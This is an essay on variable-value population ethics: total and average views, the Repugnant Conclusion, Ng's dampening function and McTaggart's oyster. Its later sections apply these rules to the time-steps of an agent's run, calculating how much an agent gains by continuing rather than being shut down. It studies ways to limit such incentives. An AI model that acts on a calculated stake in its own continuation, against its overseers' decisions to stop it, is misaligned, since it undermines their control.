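# Variable-value views and the diminishing value of additional time-steps

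## What are variable-value views, and what problem were they meant to solve?

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect how many people will ever live, and which people. Examples include having another child and adopting a climate policy that alters how many people the Earth can support. On a variable-value view, an extra life of a given quality adds less value the more lives there already are. The philosopher Thomas Hurka proposed the idea in 1983, and the economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave it a full mathematical form in papers from 1986 and 1989.

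The same arithmetic can apply to a single agent. Suppose an agent runs for some number of time-steps, each good or bad to some degree, until it finishes or somebody shuts it down. If each further good step adds its full value to the run, the agent's reason to take the next step never weakens. A rule on which further steps add less and less value might limit its reason to continue. Philosophers tested this kind of rule on populations and found the features that determine whether it would do this and what problems it would cause, so we start with populations.

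### Totals and averages

A *population axiology* is an ordering of possible histories of the world from better to worse, where the number of people may differ between histories. Greaves's survey *Population axiology* describes each history by the people who ever live in it and a number for each person's lifetime well-being. A life above zero is worth living for the person who has it, a life at zero is neutral, and a life below zero is not worth living.

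The total view ranks populations by their total well-being, and the average view ranks them by their well-being per person. If n is the number of people and m is their mean well-being, a population's value is n × m on the total view and m on the average view. Ten people at level 100 have a total of 1,000 and an average of 100, while two thousand people at level 1 have a total of 2,000 and an average of 1. The larger population is therefore better on the total view and much worse on the average view. As Arrhenius (2000) points out in *Future Generations*, the two views can disagree only about populations of different sizes.

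The example just given is a small case of what Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. On the total view, for any population of people with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better, "even though its members have lives that are barely worth living" (Parfit, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*). If n people live at a high level u₁, then m people at a low positive level u₂ have a larger total as soon as m is greater than n × u₁/u₂. Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, compares a billion very happy people with an enormous population living lives of drudgery that are only just worth living. With levels of 100 and 1, any drudging population of more than 100 billion has the larger total.

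The proof relies on an assumption that Arrhenius states explicitly: for every possible population, there is a larger possible one at the same level. If there were a greatest possible population size, there would be no larger population to compare with one of that size at a very high level. Arrhenius thinks the assumption is safe, since anyone who can imagine a population of some finite size can also imagine it with one more person.

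Philosophers disagree about whether the Repugnant Conclusion is really repugnant. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, count J. L. Mackie, R. M. Hare and Michael Huemer among the writers who suggest that it may be acceptable. But most of the field has treated it as something a good theory should avoid. The average view avoids it easily, because if only the mean matters, no number of lives at level 1 can make up for the loss of lives at level 100.

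On the average view, the number of people has no value, even where it seems to matter a great deal. Sider retells a case of Parfit's in which Adam and Eve are alone in the world, each with a life at +100. They can create one hundred further people, each with a life at +99, without affecting their own lives. Creating them raises the total from 200 to 10,100 but lowers the average from 100 to about 99.02. The average view therefore implies that the world becomes worse, and a utilitarian who maximises the average must say that Adam and Eve would act wrongly, although the new people would have splendid lives and nobody would lose anything. Sider concludes that quantity does have some value, "particularly when the population is so low".

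The average view violates *Mere Addition*, the principle that adding people whose lives are worth living, with no effect on anybody else, does not make things worse. Greaves reports that many people are willing to give up this principle on reflection, but finds it puzzling how they could be right. The extra people are glad to be alive, if they have any view on it, and they hurt no one.

Arrhenius adds an objection that mirrors Parfit's. On the average view, for any population with very high well-being, however large, there is a better one that consists of a single person who is slightly happier. One person at 101 beats a billion people at 100. Arrhenius calls this the Reversed Repugnant Conclusion. (The average view also implies that adding bad lives can be better than adding good ones, which Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion.)

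The total view goes wrong, if it does, when populations are very large and lives are poor. The average view has trouble when the population is tiny, as in the Adam and Eve case. This is a reason to look for a rule that resembles summing for small populations and averaging for large ones.

### Hurka's curves

*Value and population size* (Hurka 1983) starts from a judgement that Hurka thinks many people share, that increases in population have more value when there are few people than when there are many, even apart from their effects on people who already exist. According to Sider, Hurka supports this judgement with a comparison to endangered species. People go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species simply because so few are left, but they don't make the same effort for one more member of a common species. Perhaps human lives are similar. If there were very few people,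 adding more would make the world considerably better, while in a crowded world the way to make a large difference would be to improve the quality of lives.

The comparison suggests a rule about well-being but doesn't establish one. People value the last few rhinoceroses at least partly because they keep the species alive, and a miserable rhinoceros can do that as well as a contented one. The case for saving the animal would therefore hold even if its own well-being had the same value at every population size. The Adam and Eve case supports Hurka's view better, because the only things at stake in it are the number of lives and how good they are.

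Hurka presents his proposal as a graph that plots a population's value against its size, with a separate curve for each level of average well-being. On the total view, these curves would be straight lines rising from the origin, steeper for higher averages. On the average view, they would be flat. Hurka's curves rise steeply at first, then level out, each towards its own ceiling. Arrhenius, who reproduces the graph, points out that doubling the number of people at a constant average always gives less than twice the value, while doubling the average at a constant number always gives exactly twice the value, so the ceilings are evenly spaced.

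Hurka offers more than one principle of this kind. Sider discusses the simpler one, V1, and leaves V2 aside. As Sider understands V1, there is a curve for each level of average well-being, and a world's value is the height of the curve for its average at the world's population size. Bossert and colleagues read Hurka more narrowly, as having defined his principles only for populations in which everyone is equally well off. The difference matters when we add a person who is worse off than the rest. On Sider's reading, we can evaluate this change directly by moving one place to the right and down to a lower curve, but on the narrower reading we first need a further rule for unequal populations.

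The value of an extra person in a very small population is also disputed. According to Arrhenius, Hurka argues that such a person should add *more* than their own well-being, so that growth could be worth having even if it lowered total well-being. Arrhenius suspects that this confuses practical reasons for growth with intrinsic value. A tiny population may have excellent reasons to grow because of what growth would lead to, but unless Hurka means that growth is good in itself, those reasons should not count toward the intrinsic value of the extra life. The main idea does not depend on how this dispute is settled, and the later versions of the rule include no such bonus.

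Sider calls these theories "compromise theories" and sets two conditions for them. First, as the population grows, the value added by further happy people at a given level of well-being must approach zero, in a way that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Second, a world's value must be close to its total well-being when its population is small and close to its average well-being when its population is large. "Close to the average" can only mean close to *proportional* to the average, since a world's value may level out at ten times the average, or a billion times.

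Parfit considered the idea but did not pursue it. Arrhenius reports that Parfit thought it would, for large populations, amount to giving the sum of well-being its ordinary value up to some upper limit. Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, was harsher and rejected both the compromise and the average view.

### Ng's dampening function

Ng turned the family of curves into a formula. Bossert and colleagues credit his 1986 paper with the first fully specified version, one that covers unequal populations as well as equal ones. The value of a population is

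V = f(n) × m,

where m is again mean well-being and f is a *dampening function* that depends on the number of people and on nothing else. The function must be positive, and it must never fall as n rises. A rule of this form is a *number-dampened rule*. Both of the older views are special cases of it. If f(n) = n, then V is the total. If f is constant, V is the average up to a fixed multiple, and the ranking is that of the average view.

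Many functions lie between those two cases, but a function that merely flattens as n grows is not enough to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose f(n) is the square root of n. Each extra person then adds less than the one before, yet the function grows without limit. Ten people at level 100 have a value of about 316, and a little over 100,000 people at level 1 have more, so the Repugnant Conclusion still follows but requires a larger population. Bossert and colleagues state that a number-dampened rule avoids it if and only if f is bounded, meaning that there is some number F which f(n) never exceeds. People at level 1 can then never have a combined value above F, however many there are, and a moderately large population of very happy people can exceed that.

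In the version that Ng published in 1989, under the name Theory X′, the dampening function is bounded. Arrhenius gives it as a geometric series:

f(n) = 1 + k + k² + … + k^(n−1) = (1 − k^n)/(1 − k), with k between 0 and 1.

The first person counts for 1, the second adds k to the count, the third adds k², and so on. Multiplying the series by k and subtracting the result from the original cancels everything except 1 − k^n, so (1 − k) × f(n) = 1 − k^n. Dividing by 1 − k gives the short form on the right. As n grows, k^n shrinks towards zero and f(n) approaches 1/(1 − k). The geometric series is one choice among many. Greaves describes the variable-value theory of Hurka and Ng only by the shape of the curve, which can be any strictly increasing and strictly concave function with a horizontal asymptote, so the value of each addition need not fall by the same proportion every time.

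With k = 0.9 the ceiling is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. The function then takes these values:

| Number of people, n | f(n) | f(n) as a share of n | Increase in f due to the last person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 95% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 4.10 | 82% | 0.66 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 65% | 0.39 |
| 20 | 8.78 | 44% | 0.14 |
| 50 | 9.95 | 20% | 0.006 |
| 100 | 9.9997 | 10% | 0.00003 |

For two people, the rule gives a value within 5 per cent of the plain sum. For fifty or more people, the value is close to its ceiling, at about ten times the population's mean. Doubling the population from ten to twenty at the same mean raises its value by about 35 per cent. In general, doubling a population of n at the same mean multiplies its value by 1 + k^n, which is always less than 2.

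How long the rule stays close to summing depends on k. For small n, the share in the third column is roughly 1 − (n − 1)(1 − k)/2, so the rule resembles summing only while n is small compared with 1/(1 − k), which is also the ceiling. With k = 0.99, the ceiling is 100, and ten people count for 9.56 instead of the 6.51 they count for with k = 0.9. A k of 0.9 keeps the arithmetic simple, but it would be absurd as a proposal about humanity. To keep the rule near summing for a population of ten billion, k would have to differ from 1 by much less than one part in ten billion.

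It is tempting to think of the powers of k as weights on particular people, so that the first person's well-being counts in full and the hundredth person's hardly at all. The rule does not work like that. The powers of k only go into the head-count, which then multiplies a mean to which everyone contributes equally. Each person's well-being has the same weight, f(n)/n, and that weight *falls for everyone* when somebody new arrives. (Other writers do rank people and then weight them. Sider's geometrism gives the largest weight among good lives to the best-off, and the rank-discounted rule of Asheim and Zuber gives the largest weight to the worst-off.)

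The rule works best in the Adam and Eve case. With k = 0.9, the two alone have a value of 1.9 × 100 = 190. Adding the hundred extra people lowers the mean to 99.02 but raises f almost to 10, so the value rises to about 990. The rule also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten people at level 100 are worth 651, and no number of people at level 1 can be worth more than 10. This is a stronger result than most opponents of the Repugnant Conclusion would ask for, because with this k a single person at level 11 is better than any number of people at level 1.

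The rule handles Arrhenius's reversed case less well. One person at 101 is no longer better than a billion people at 100, since the values are 101 and 1,000. But a hundred people at 101 are still better than the billion, by 1,010 to 1,000. Once both populations are large enough to be near the ceiling, the rule ranks them almost as the average view does. A larger k raises the population size at which this happens, but it happens for every k below 1.

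Mere Addition also fails, because adding a person lowers the weight f(n)/n that everyone shares. Suppose a hundred people live at level 100 and one person is added at level 50, again with k = 0.9. The newcomer contributes 50 × 0.099, or 4.95. But the shared weight falls from just under 0.100 to 0.099, and since the original hundred have a total well-being of 10,000, their contribution drops by 9.90. The population's value therefore falls by 4.95, although everyone has a life worth living and the original hundred lives are unchanged. In general, adding people who lower the mean from Q to Q − a makes the population worse whenever f grows by a smaller factor than Q/(Q − a).

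Such failures can also occur in small populations. If one person at level 1 is added to Adam and Eve, the mean drops to 67, f rises from 1.9 to 2.71, and the value falls from 190 to about 182. Under the rule, adding the hundred new people in Parfit's original story is an improvement partly because the population is small, but also because they are nearly as happy as Adam and Eve. If k is much closer to 1, adding the one person at level 1 is an improvement too. At k = 0.999, it raises the value from 199.9 to 200.8. The rule then behaves like the total view over a wider range, and the ceiling rises to 1,000.

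### Ng's impossibility result

Ng argued that no change of formula could fix these failures of Mere Addition without giving up something else Parfit wanted. Parfit had called the theory that would satisfy everything he wanted from population ethics "Theory X", and had not found it. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, concludes that no such theory exists, because Mere Addition and a second principle together imply the Repugnant Conclusion.

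The second principle, *Non-Antiegalitarianism*, is that if two populations contain the same people, and the second has higher total well-being and everyone in it is equally well off, then the second is better. Someone can accept this without thinking that equality has any value of its own. As its name suggests, the principle only rules out treating inequality as a positive good that could make up for a loss of total well-being. Greaves says that violating the principle "seems unacceptable".

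The argument needs three populations, and the numbers here are chosen for convenience.

1. Population A has ten people at level 100.
2. Population A+ has the same ten people at the same level, and 9,990 further people at level 1. By Mere Addition, A+ is not worse than A.
3. Population Z has the same 10,000 people as A+, now all at level 1.1. The total in A+ is 10,990 and the total in Z is 11,000. Z is equal and has the higher total, so by Non-Antiegalitarianism Z is better than A+.

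If Z is better than A+, and A+ is at least as good as A, then Z is better than A, even though everyone in Z has a life barely worth living. The argument also works with numbers other than 10 and 100. If A is larger or happier, the second step needs more people, enough to bring the mean down close to the newcomers' level. The argument assumes that "better than" is transitive and that any two populations are comparable. Without comparability, "not worse than" would not imply "at least as good as".

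The three rules come apart at different places in this argument:

| Population | Total view | Average view | Number-dampened rule, k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 | 651 |
| A+: the ten, and 9,990 at 1 | 10,990 | 1.099 | 10.99 |
| Z: 10,000 people at 1.1 | 11,000 | 1.1 | 11.00 |

Both steps hold on the total view, so it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. On the average view and Ng's rule, the first step fails because A+ is far worse than A, while the second holds by a small margin. On Sider's geometrism, the second step fails instead. Geometrism therefore keeps Mere Addition and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but it sometimes ranks a more equal population with a larger total below a less equal one with a smaller total.

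Ng describes Theory X′ as meeting all of Parfit's requirements except Mere Addition "in less compelling cases". That description fits the case of the hundredth-and-first person above, where many people would readily accept that one more mediocre life is no improvement. It fits slightly less well for the step from A to A+, where adding 9,990 people with lives worth living lowers the value of the world from 651 to 11. The rule must count such additions as making the world worse if it is to block the route to Z, so no choice of a bounded f could avoid all such cases.

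Ng responded to the result by keeping Mere Addition. He found the case for the Repugnant Conclusion compelling, and held that impartial comparisons between possible future generations should use the total principle. He reserved Theory X′ for choices where people's own interests are at stake. Ng thinks people may then choose to be partial and trade the good of future people off against their own, and maximising number-dampened well-being is a way to do that. He could therefore fully accept an objection to Theory X′ as a theory of impartial value. Hurka's rule has the same form, but he offers it as an account of which populations are better.

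### From people to steps

Ng prefers the total principle for comparing populations impartially. This does not settle how a single agent should value the length of its own existence, because an agent deciding how long to continue is not making such a comparison. Stating that question precisely requires an agent, a sequence of time-steps, a value for each step, and the possibility of shutdown.

A *run* is one agent's period of operation, from start to shutdown, and a *step* is one unit of time within it. Each step has a *step value*, a number for how good or bad that step is, with zero as neutral. A run has n steps, and their mean value is m. The model does not specify whether a step's value comes from the agent's own experience or its progress on some task, or whether the agent or somebody else decides when to stop.

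The same formulas apply when we replace people with time-steps. A run of n steps with average value m is worth n × m if step values add up, m if only their average counts, and f(n) × m under a number-dampened rule. The results for runs are calculations from these formulas, and Hurka's and Ng's claims about populations don't depend on those results.

Summing the values of the steps favors longer runs, because each extra step with a positive value adds that value to the total, no matter how many steps came before it. With averaging, an extra step raises the mean only if its value is above the mean of the run so far.

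If an agent runs for 100 steps, each worth 10, and then for one more step worth 5, the sum rises from 1,000 to 1,005 and the mean falls from 10 to about 9.95. *Average Utilitarianisms* (Hurka 1982) drew this contrast for human lives a year before Hurka's paper on population size. If the happiness in a life is the sum over its moments, then for any ideal life of finite length, some vastly longer life would be better to have lived, even though its moments are on average barely worth having. This doesn't follow if happiness is averaged over moments.

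## Can a rule for counting lives be used to count moments?

Hurka's 1982 paper points out that to measure the happiness in human history, a utilitarian has to combine amounts across both persons and times, and can sum across one while averaging across the other. The order in which the amounts are combined makes no difference in classical utilitarianism, which sums across both, but it matters a great deal if a theory averages across either.

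For example, suppose Ann lives for two moments at level 10, and Ben lives only for the first of them, at level 4. If we total each life and then average over lives, we get (20 + 4)/2, or 12. If we average over the people alive at each moment and then add up the moments, we get 7 + 10, or 17. Now suppose Ben also lives through the second moment at level 4. The first result rises from 12 to 14, and the second falls from 17 to 14. The extra moment makes the world better on the first theory and worse on the second, although both sum over times and average over persons.

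### Averaging over a life

Hurka distinguishes six average theories. One of them, A1, totals the happiness in each life and averages over all the lives ever lived. Under A1, Ben's extra moment is an improvement because it adds to a life already in the average. A1's problem is how it treats new lives. Hurka imagines that every life so far has contained 100,000 units of happiness, compared with about 1,000 in the best lives today, and that a change of climate will reduce all later lives to 90,000. In that case, A1 implies that people should stop having children and let humanity die out.

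A3 takes the average happiness per moment within each life, then averages those averages. It has the same implication about children as A1, and a further one about people who are already alive. Hurka's example is a man who has enjoyed 1,000 units of happiness in every year so far and will enjoy 900 in every year to come, on a scale where the best year anyone has today is 10. The coming years would lower his average, so A3 implies that he must not live them and that other people should kill him. If his past years had been at 800 instead, A3 would imply that he ought to live on.

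Of the remaining theories, A2 and A4 average over the people alive at each moment and then sum or average over moments. A5 and A6 sum over people and average over times, which Hurka thinks is probably the least attractive combination.

If only one agent ever exists, the six theories reduce to two. Summing and averaging over persons give the same result when there is only one, so A1 and A2 both add up the steps of the agent's run, and the other four average them. The case of the 1,000 and the 900 then applies directly to a run, and an averaging agent in that position would have a reason to stop.

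A number-dampened rule only delays this result. If the steps are years and k = 0.9, adding a year at 900 slightly raises the value of a life that already has 33 years at 1,000, but slightly lowers the value of one that has 34.

### McTaggart's oyster

Summing over moments has the opposite problem. It ranks a barely good life above an excellent one if the barely good life is long enough. Eighty years at 1,000 units a year total 80,000 units, and a life at 1 unit a year exceeds that total in its 80,001st year. Temkin (2008), in *Aggregation Within Lives*, calls this the Single Life Repugnant Conclusion. He traces it to the British idealist J. M. E. McTaggart, who discussed it in *The Nature of Existence* decades before Parfit wrote about populations.

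In *Oysters and Experience Machines*, Kraut (2017) retells McTaggart's comparison of two lives. One is "oyster-like", with hardly any consciousness and a very small surplus of pleasure over pain. The other is a human life of a million years, full of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure. McTaggart held that the oyster-like life would be better if it lasted long enough, and a million times better if it lasted longer still. Unlike most people who discuss the Repugnant Conclusion, he accepted the result.

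The blog post *Utilitarianism Wins Outright Part 32* defends the same view as him. It quotes a version of the choice by the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which an angel offers a soul either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will die at seventy-seven, or an oyster's life of any length the soul likes. The post argues that the oyster's life is better by orders of magnitude. Kraut expects his audience to disagree, and most people probably would.

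Temkin thinks McTaggart's case matters for population ethics too. Many philosophers who refuse to add up well-being across lives appeal to the *separateness of persons*, an idea they take from John Rawls and Robert Nozick. A large gain to one person can't simply cancel a loss to another, they argue, because nobody experiences both. This gives no reason to object to adding within one life, which philosophers have mostly left unchallenged. But McTaggart's case involves only one life, so if adding up faint pleasures is wrong there, the separateness of persons can't fully explain why it seems wrong in Parfit's case. Temkin concludes that adding is sometimes the wrong way to value a single life, and that we should reject the additive account of self-interest, which he finds in the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick.

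### The symmetry objection

Sidgwick asked how someone who cares only about their own pleasure can give equal weight to pleasures at different times in their life but no weight to the pleasures of others, when weighing pleasures across times and across persons are problems of exactly the same form. Hurka asks the same question about methods of calculation, because A1 and A2 average over persons but sum over times. If the two problems are formally analogous, anyone who treats them differently needs to identify a relevant difference between persons and times, and Hurka finds it hard to see what that difference could be. He calls this the symmetry objection.

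The objection applies to theories that use different rules for persons and times. Someone who thinks that extra lives have diminishing value, but that the steps of a run simply add up, has to explain why the two differ. A theory that uses the same rule for both escapes the objection, whether it sums, averages or uses a number-dampened rule. A3 and A4 escape it by averaging throughout, though Hurka thinks their implications are even worse than those of A1 and A2. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, still describes aggregation across times and across persons as "parallel issues", and finds difficulties in every answer to either.

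The usual explanation is again the separateness of persons. The essay *Separateness of Persons* uses the example of a visit to the dentist, which is unpleasant now but prevents worse pain later. The visit is prudent because the same person suffers and benefits. A policy that hurt one person to spare another would need more justification.

This is a real difference between persons and times, but it gives no reason to prefer summing to its rivals. The visit to the dentist doesn't change the length of the patient's life. For a fixed number of steps, the sum, the mean and f(n) × m all rise and fall together, so someone who averaged over moments would go to the dentist too. Temkin similarly complains that talk of separateness may have led some writers to confuse compensation with moral balancing. When a loss and a gain fall to the same person, that person receives some compensation, but we can't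 infer from this how much a very long series of small gains amounts to.

### Diminishing value within one life

Hurka took up the question again in his 1993 book on perfectionism, the view that a good life consists of excellences such as knowledge and achievement, perhaps alongside pleasure. The book's chapter on aggregation covers the times in a life as well as the people in a society. He rejects adding because it leads to repugnant conclusions, which he thinks are even more repellent for perfectionist values than for others. This is plausible, since ten thousand years of learning telephone numbers seems a particularly poor exchange for a few decades of serious science. Hurka defends a view between adding and averaging, on which further excellence has diminishing marginal value.

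Hurka's case depends on the kind of good. He argues that some principles of aggregation are attractive for perfectionist values and not for others, so within one life his argument applies to knowledge and achievement but not automatically to pleasure. In *Value Theory*, he notes that many people believe a career in sport or art is better if it ends near its peak than if it continues through a long decline, as an averaging view would imply. But he finds averaging hard to accept for pain, or for all values taken together. If this is right, a dampened rule is easier to defend when a run's step values measure what the agent achieves than when they measure how the agent feels.

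Kraut considers diminishing marginal value as one of four explanations of where McTaggart goes wrong. On this explanation, the oyster's pleasures keep adding to its well-being forever, but by smaller and smaller amounts, so the total approaches a limit without reaching it, as it does under a bounded dampening function. If each step is a year and k = 0.9, the total for an oyster at level 1 never exceeds 10, while a human life of 85 years at level 100 is worth almost 1,000.

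Additional years of the human life also lose value under this rule. The first fifty years are worth 995, so thirty-five more splendid years add only 5. Choosing k = 0.99 helps considerably, because the human life is then worth about 3,950 after fifty years and 5,744 after eighty-five, while the oyster's life can never be worth more than 100. Kraut sees the need for some such adjustment, since he says human goods may also diminish, provided they do so slowly or late enough for a normal human life to be worth more than the oyster's.

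Kraut's other three explanations don't need a diminishing series. One is that after some days or years the pleasure stops being good for the oyster altogether, even though the oyster still feels it. Another is that the oyster has no conception of itself as something that lasts, so it may want to eat now but doesn't want to eat tomorrow. It therefore has one good now and another later without ever having *more* good over time.

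Kraut's preferred explanation is that some goods belong to a higher order than others, so that enough of a higher good is better than any amount of a lower one. He compares a student who writes many C papers with one who writes fewer A papers. The second is the better student no matter how many more C papers the first one writes. Kraut says the superiority of higher goods needs no explanation, because people who have experienced both kinds of good can see that it is true.

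Hurka is suspicious of claims like this. In *Value Theory* he says that whatever makes pleasure good at all also seems to make it good enough to outweigh other goods at least sometimes. His main target is the claim that even the *smallest* amount of a higher good outweighs any amount of a lower one. That claim is stronger than Kraut's, but Hurka's reason also counts to some extent against Kraut's.

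If Kraut is right, the oyster's life is worse because of what it contains, and its pleasures could keep their full value forever. Rejecting McTaggart's conclusion would then give no reason to think that further time-steps of the *same* quality add less and less. An agent whose run contained only excellent steps could gain as much from the millionth as from the first.

### The order of the moments

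Summing, averaging and dampening all ignore the order of the values. Five steps with values of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 have a sum of 30, a mean of 6, and a value of about 24.6 under the number-dampened rule with k = 0.9. Reversing the steps changes none of these figures. Ignoring order seems right for populations, since listing the same people in a different order doesn't make a population better, but it is controversial for the moments of a life.

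In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman (1991) compares two lives. One goes from a deprived childhood, a troubled youth and early setbacks to success in middle age and a peaceful retirement. The other goes from a blissful childhood and early triumphs to disaster and a miserable old age. Velleman thinks most people would judge the improving life to be better, even if both contain equal sums of momentary well-being. He claims only that this judgement is reasonable to consider, whereas treating well-being as additive would rule it out from the start.

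A defender of adding can reply that people who make this judgement tacitly assume that adults' joys and miseries are more intense than children's. Velleman doubts this, and thinks that people asked for their reason would be more likely to say that an improving life is better than a worsening one, other things being equal. Dorsey (2015) calls the claim that the order of good and bad times can matter to a life as a whole the Shape of a Life Hypothesis.

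The philosopher Michael Slote had explained such judgements by a preference for goods that come late in life. Velleman argues that timing alone isn't enough to explain them. He suspects that a politician who knew nothing else about his life would be indifferent between having ten successful years in his thirties and having them in his fifties. The politician would care once he learned that the later success would complete a slow climb and the earlier one would come just before a sudden fall. On this view, the meaning that one event gives to another is what matters. Years of effort are a good investment if they end in an election victory, but superfluous if the same person instead wins the lottery and retires, even if he is just as happy from day to day.

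If Velleman is right, the number of earlier steps is a poor guide to what the next step adds. The thousandth step of a run might add more than any before it because it completes a project on which the previous 999 depended. A pleasant second step might make the run worse because it ruins the project. Velleman also rejects the obvious repair of valuing the whole life first and then dividing that value among its moments. He argues that how well someone is doing at a given moment is a fact about that moment, which later events don't change, though they do change what the moment contributes to the life.

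Mere Addition also becomes harder to apply, because it concerns only additions that affect nobody else. A further step may leave every earlier step exactly as good as it was and still change what those steps contribute to the run. *Value Theory* describes two ways of recording such effects. One assigns extra value to the whole, beyond that of its parts, and the other lets the parts themselves become better or worse. Hurka says the overall value can come out the same either way, but anyone using a number-dampened rule has to choose between them. Changes in the values of the steps can go into the mean, m, and are then dampened along with everything else. Value that belongs only to the whole has no place in f(n) × m, so the rule would need an extra term for it.

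According to Jeff McMahan's review of Kraut's *The Quality of Life* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kraut, by contrast, denies that an upward or downward slope adds or subtracts value by itself, and he assesses lifetime well-being by adding up the well-being of shorter periods. He makes an exception for goods of different orders. If someone with severe dementia has only oyster-like pleasures, those pleasures don't combine into a single sum with the person's earlier well-being. On this view, the order of time-steps doesn't prevent us from counting them, but there is less reason to make additional steps count for less, since Kraut can deal with the oyster case without diminishing value.

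### Which reasons carry over to steps

Hurka's comparison with endangered species doesn't apply to time-steps. The last few animals keep their species alive, but the hundredth step of a run keeps the run in existence just as much as the second one did, so the comparison gives no reason to value early steps more than later ones.

The Adam and Eve case carries over better to time-steps. Its counterpart is a run of two steps at 100 that could continue for a hundred more at 99. Continuing seems clearly worthwhile, which counts against averaging. But summing also implies that continuing is worthwhile, so the case supports diminishing value only if one also judges that the same hundred steps would be worth less to a run that was already very long.

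MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, makes roughly this kind of judgement about human lives. He imagines an Uncle Joe and an Aunt Tillie who both lived full and happy lives, and says that Tillie's six additional years are irrelevant to how good the two lives were. Similarly, discovering one more self-portrait by Rembrandt, who made nearly a hundred, would not change our estimate of his greatness. MacLean does not think additional years are irrelevant for a twenty-year-old, who still has goals to achieve and potential to realise.

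But his reason concerns completeness, and the number of years is at best a rough sign of that. He had wanted all his life to see St Petersburg, where his grandfather was born, and dying before he got there would have made his life worse. If the city had been one of a hundred on a list, and he had seen only forty, missing it might not have mattered at all. So the value of further time-steps may level off when an agent's aims are interchangeable, or when it has already achieved the ones that matter most. An agent with a single aim that takes a million time-steps might gain very little until the end.

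MacLean also supports only part of what a number-dampened rule implies. He says it makes no sense to call it bad for someone to satisfy a reasonable interest in living longer, even if doing so adds nothing to the value of the life. The value of a full life would then stay level as good years were added, whereas under a number-dampened rule it can fall, as it does when a year at 900 follows 34 years at 1,000.

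A variable-value view needs a reason for later time-steps to add less value even when they are exactly as good as the first. Boredom and fatigue do not provide one, because they make the later steps worse, and a plain sum already accounts for that. This holds even if Bernard Williams is right that an immortal life would eventually become tedious. MacLean disagrees with Williams, because he thinks people have a great capacity to enjoy trivial pursuits and to repeat pleasant experiences.

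People who find McTaggart's conclusion as unattractive as Parfit's have a reason to apply a bounded rule to time-steps as well as to lives. This is probably the strongest reason to do so, though Kraut's ranking of goods would avoid McTaggart's conclusion without such a rule.

How well any of these reasons applies also depends on how closely an agent's steps are connected. McMahan points out in his review that an oyster has almost no psychological unity over time, so one endless oyster life would be no different from an endless series of oysters that each lived a few hours or days. The steps of such an agent's run would be much like separate lives, and arguments about populations would apply to them almost unchanged. But then there would hardly be a subject for whom a long run could be good, and it would be odd to say that the agent itself had a reason to continue. An agent that remembers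 and plans can have such a reason, but Velleman's objection applies most strongly to its steps, because what each step adds depends on the others.

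## How much does an agent gain by running longer under such a rule?

An agent's gain from continuing is the value of the longer run minus the value of the run if it ended now. Here n counts every step since the start of the run and no time after shutdown. The value of a run is again f(n) × m, with k = 0.9, so f has a ceiling of 10. Each step is worth 10 unless we say otherwise.

### When every step is equally good

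After n steps at quality 10, the run is worth 100 × (1 − 0.9^n), which approaches 100 if the agent continues for ever at the same quality. Continuing for ever would therefore add 100 × 0.9^n, or 10k^n/(1 − k) in general. This gain is 100 at the start, 34.9 after 10 steps and 0.5 after 50. It shrinks by a tenth with each step, so it halves about every six and a half steps.

After n steps, the next step adds 10 × 0.9^n, a tenth of the gain from running for ever. The first step adds 10 to the value of the run and the fifty-first adds about 0.05, although both steps are equally good. If step values are added together, the fifty-first step adds 10 like all the others, and the gain from running for ever has no limit. If they are averaged, more steps of the same quality add nothing.

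The gain fades at a rate that depends on k, and at k = 0.9 it fades very fast. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson study a dampening function for populations, 1 − e^(−n/α), which has the same shape. When α is about 9.5, it matches our function except for a constant factor of 10, which doesn't affect any ranking. Spears and Stefánsson ask how large α must be for the rule to agree with a modest judgement about adding people.

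In Spears and Stefánsson's example, 120 billion people have lived at level 1, a billion people have excellent lives by present standards at level 2, and a trillion people will have wonderful lives at level 10. Adding one more life at level 2 lowers the average, but they expect readers to agree that it doesn't make the world worse. The rule has that result only if α is at least 2.35 trillion, about twice the number of people in the example. With α that large, the rule is close to the total view. Suppose ten billion people have excellent lives, and a larger population has lives one hundredth as good. The larger population is better on the total view if it has more than a trillion people, and on the rule with α at 2.35 trillion if it has more than about 1.3 trillion.

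Similarly, suppose an agent has had 1,000 steps at 10, and we judge that one further step at 9.5 would not make its run worse. The rule gives this result only if k is at least about 0.9955. At that value of k, an endless run at 10 is worth about 2,200, and an agent with fifty steps behind it can still gain about 1,770 by running forever. When k = 0.9, the corresponding figures are 100 and 0.5. The gain is limited in both cases, but with the larger k it is most of what the run could ever be worth, and with the smaller k it hardly matters. Someone who wants a limited incentive for practical reasons will probably want a small k, but plausible judgements about long runs call for a larger one.

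### When the future is better than the past

Now suppose the agent has had 50 steps worth 10 each, giving its run a value of 99.5 so far, and every later step would be worth 12. As the agent continues, the mean value of its steps approaches 12 and the value of the run approaches 120. The gain approaches 20.5, about forty times the 0.5 it would approach if every later step were worth 10.

After n steps at 10, the gain from an endless future at 12 is

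20 + 100 × 0.9^n.

The second term is the gain we already found for steps of equal quality, and it shrinks as the agent gets older. The first term is the rise in the mean, 2, multiplied by the ceiling of 10. It doesn't depend on n, so the total gain is at least 20 whether the agent has already run for fifty steps or fifty million.

An old agent does take longer to collect the gain. To move the mean halfway from 10 to 12, an agent needs as many new steps at 12 as it has already had. After 50 steps, another 50 at 12 bring the value to 110, but after a million steps, reaching 110 takes another million. The next step at 12 therefore adds less and less as the agent ages, about 0.44 after 50 steps and 0.00002 after a million. How much an old agent can gain depends mainly on how long its better future will be compared with its past.

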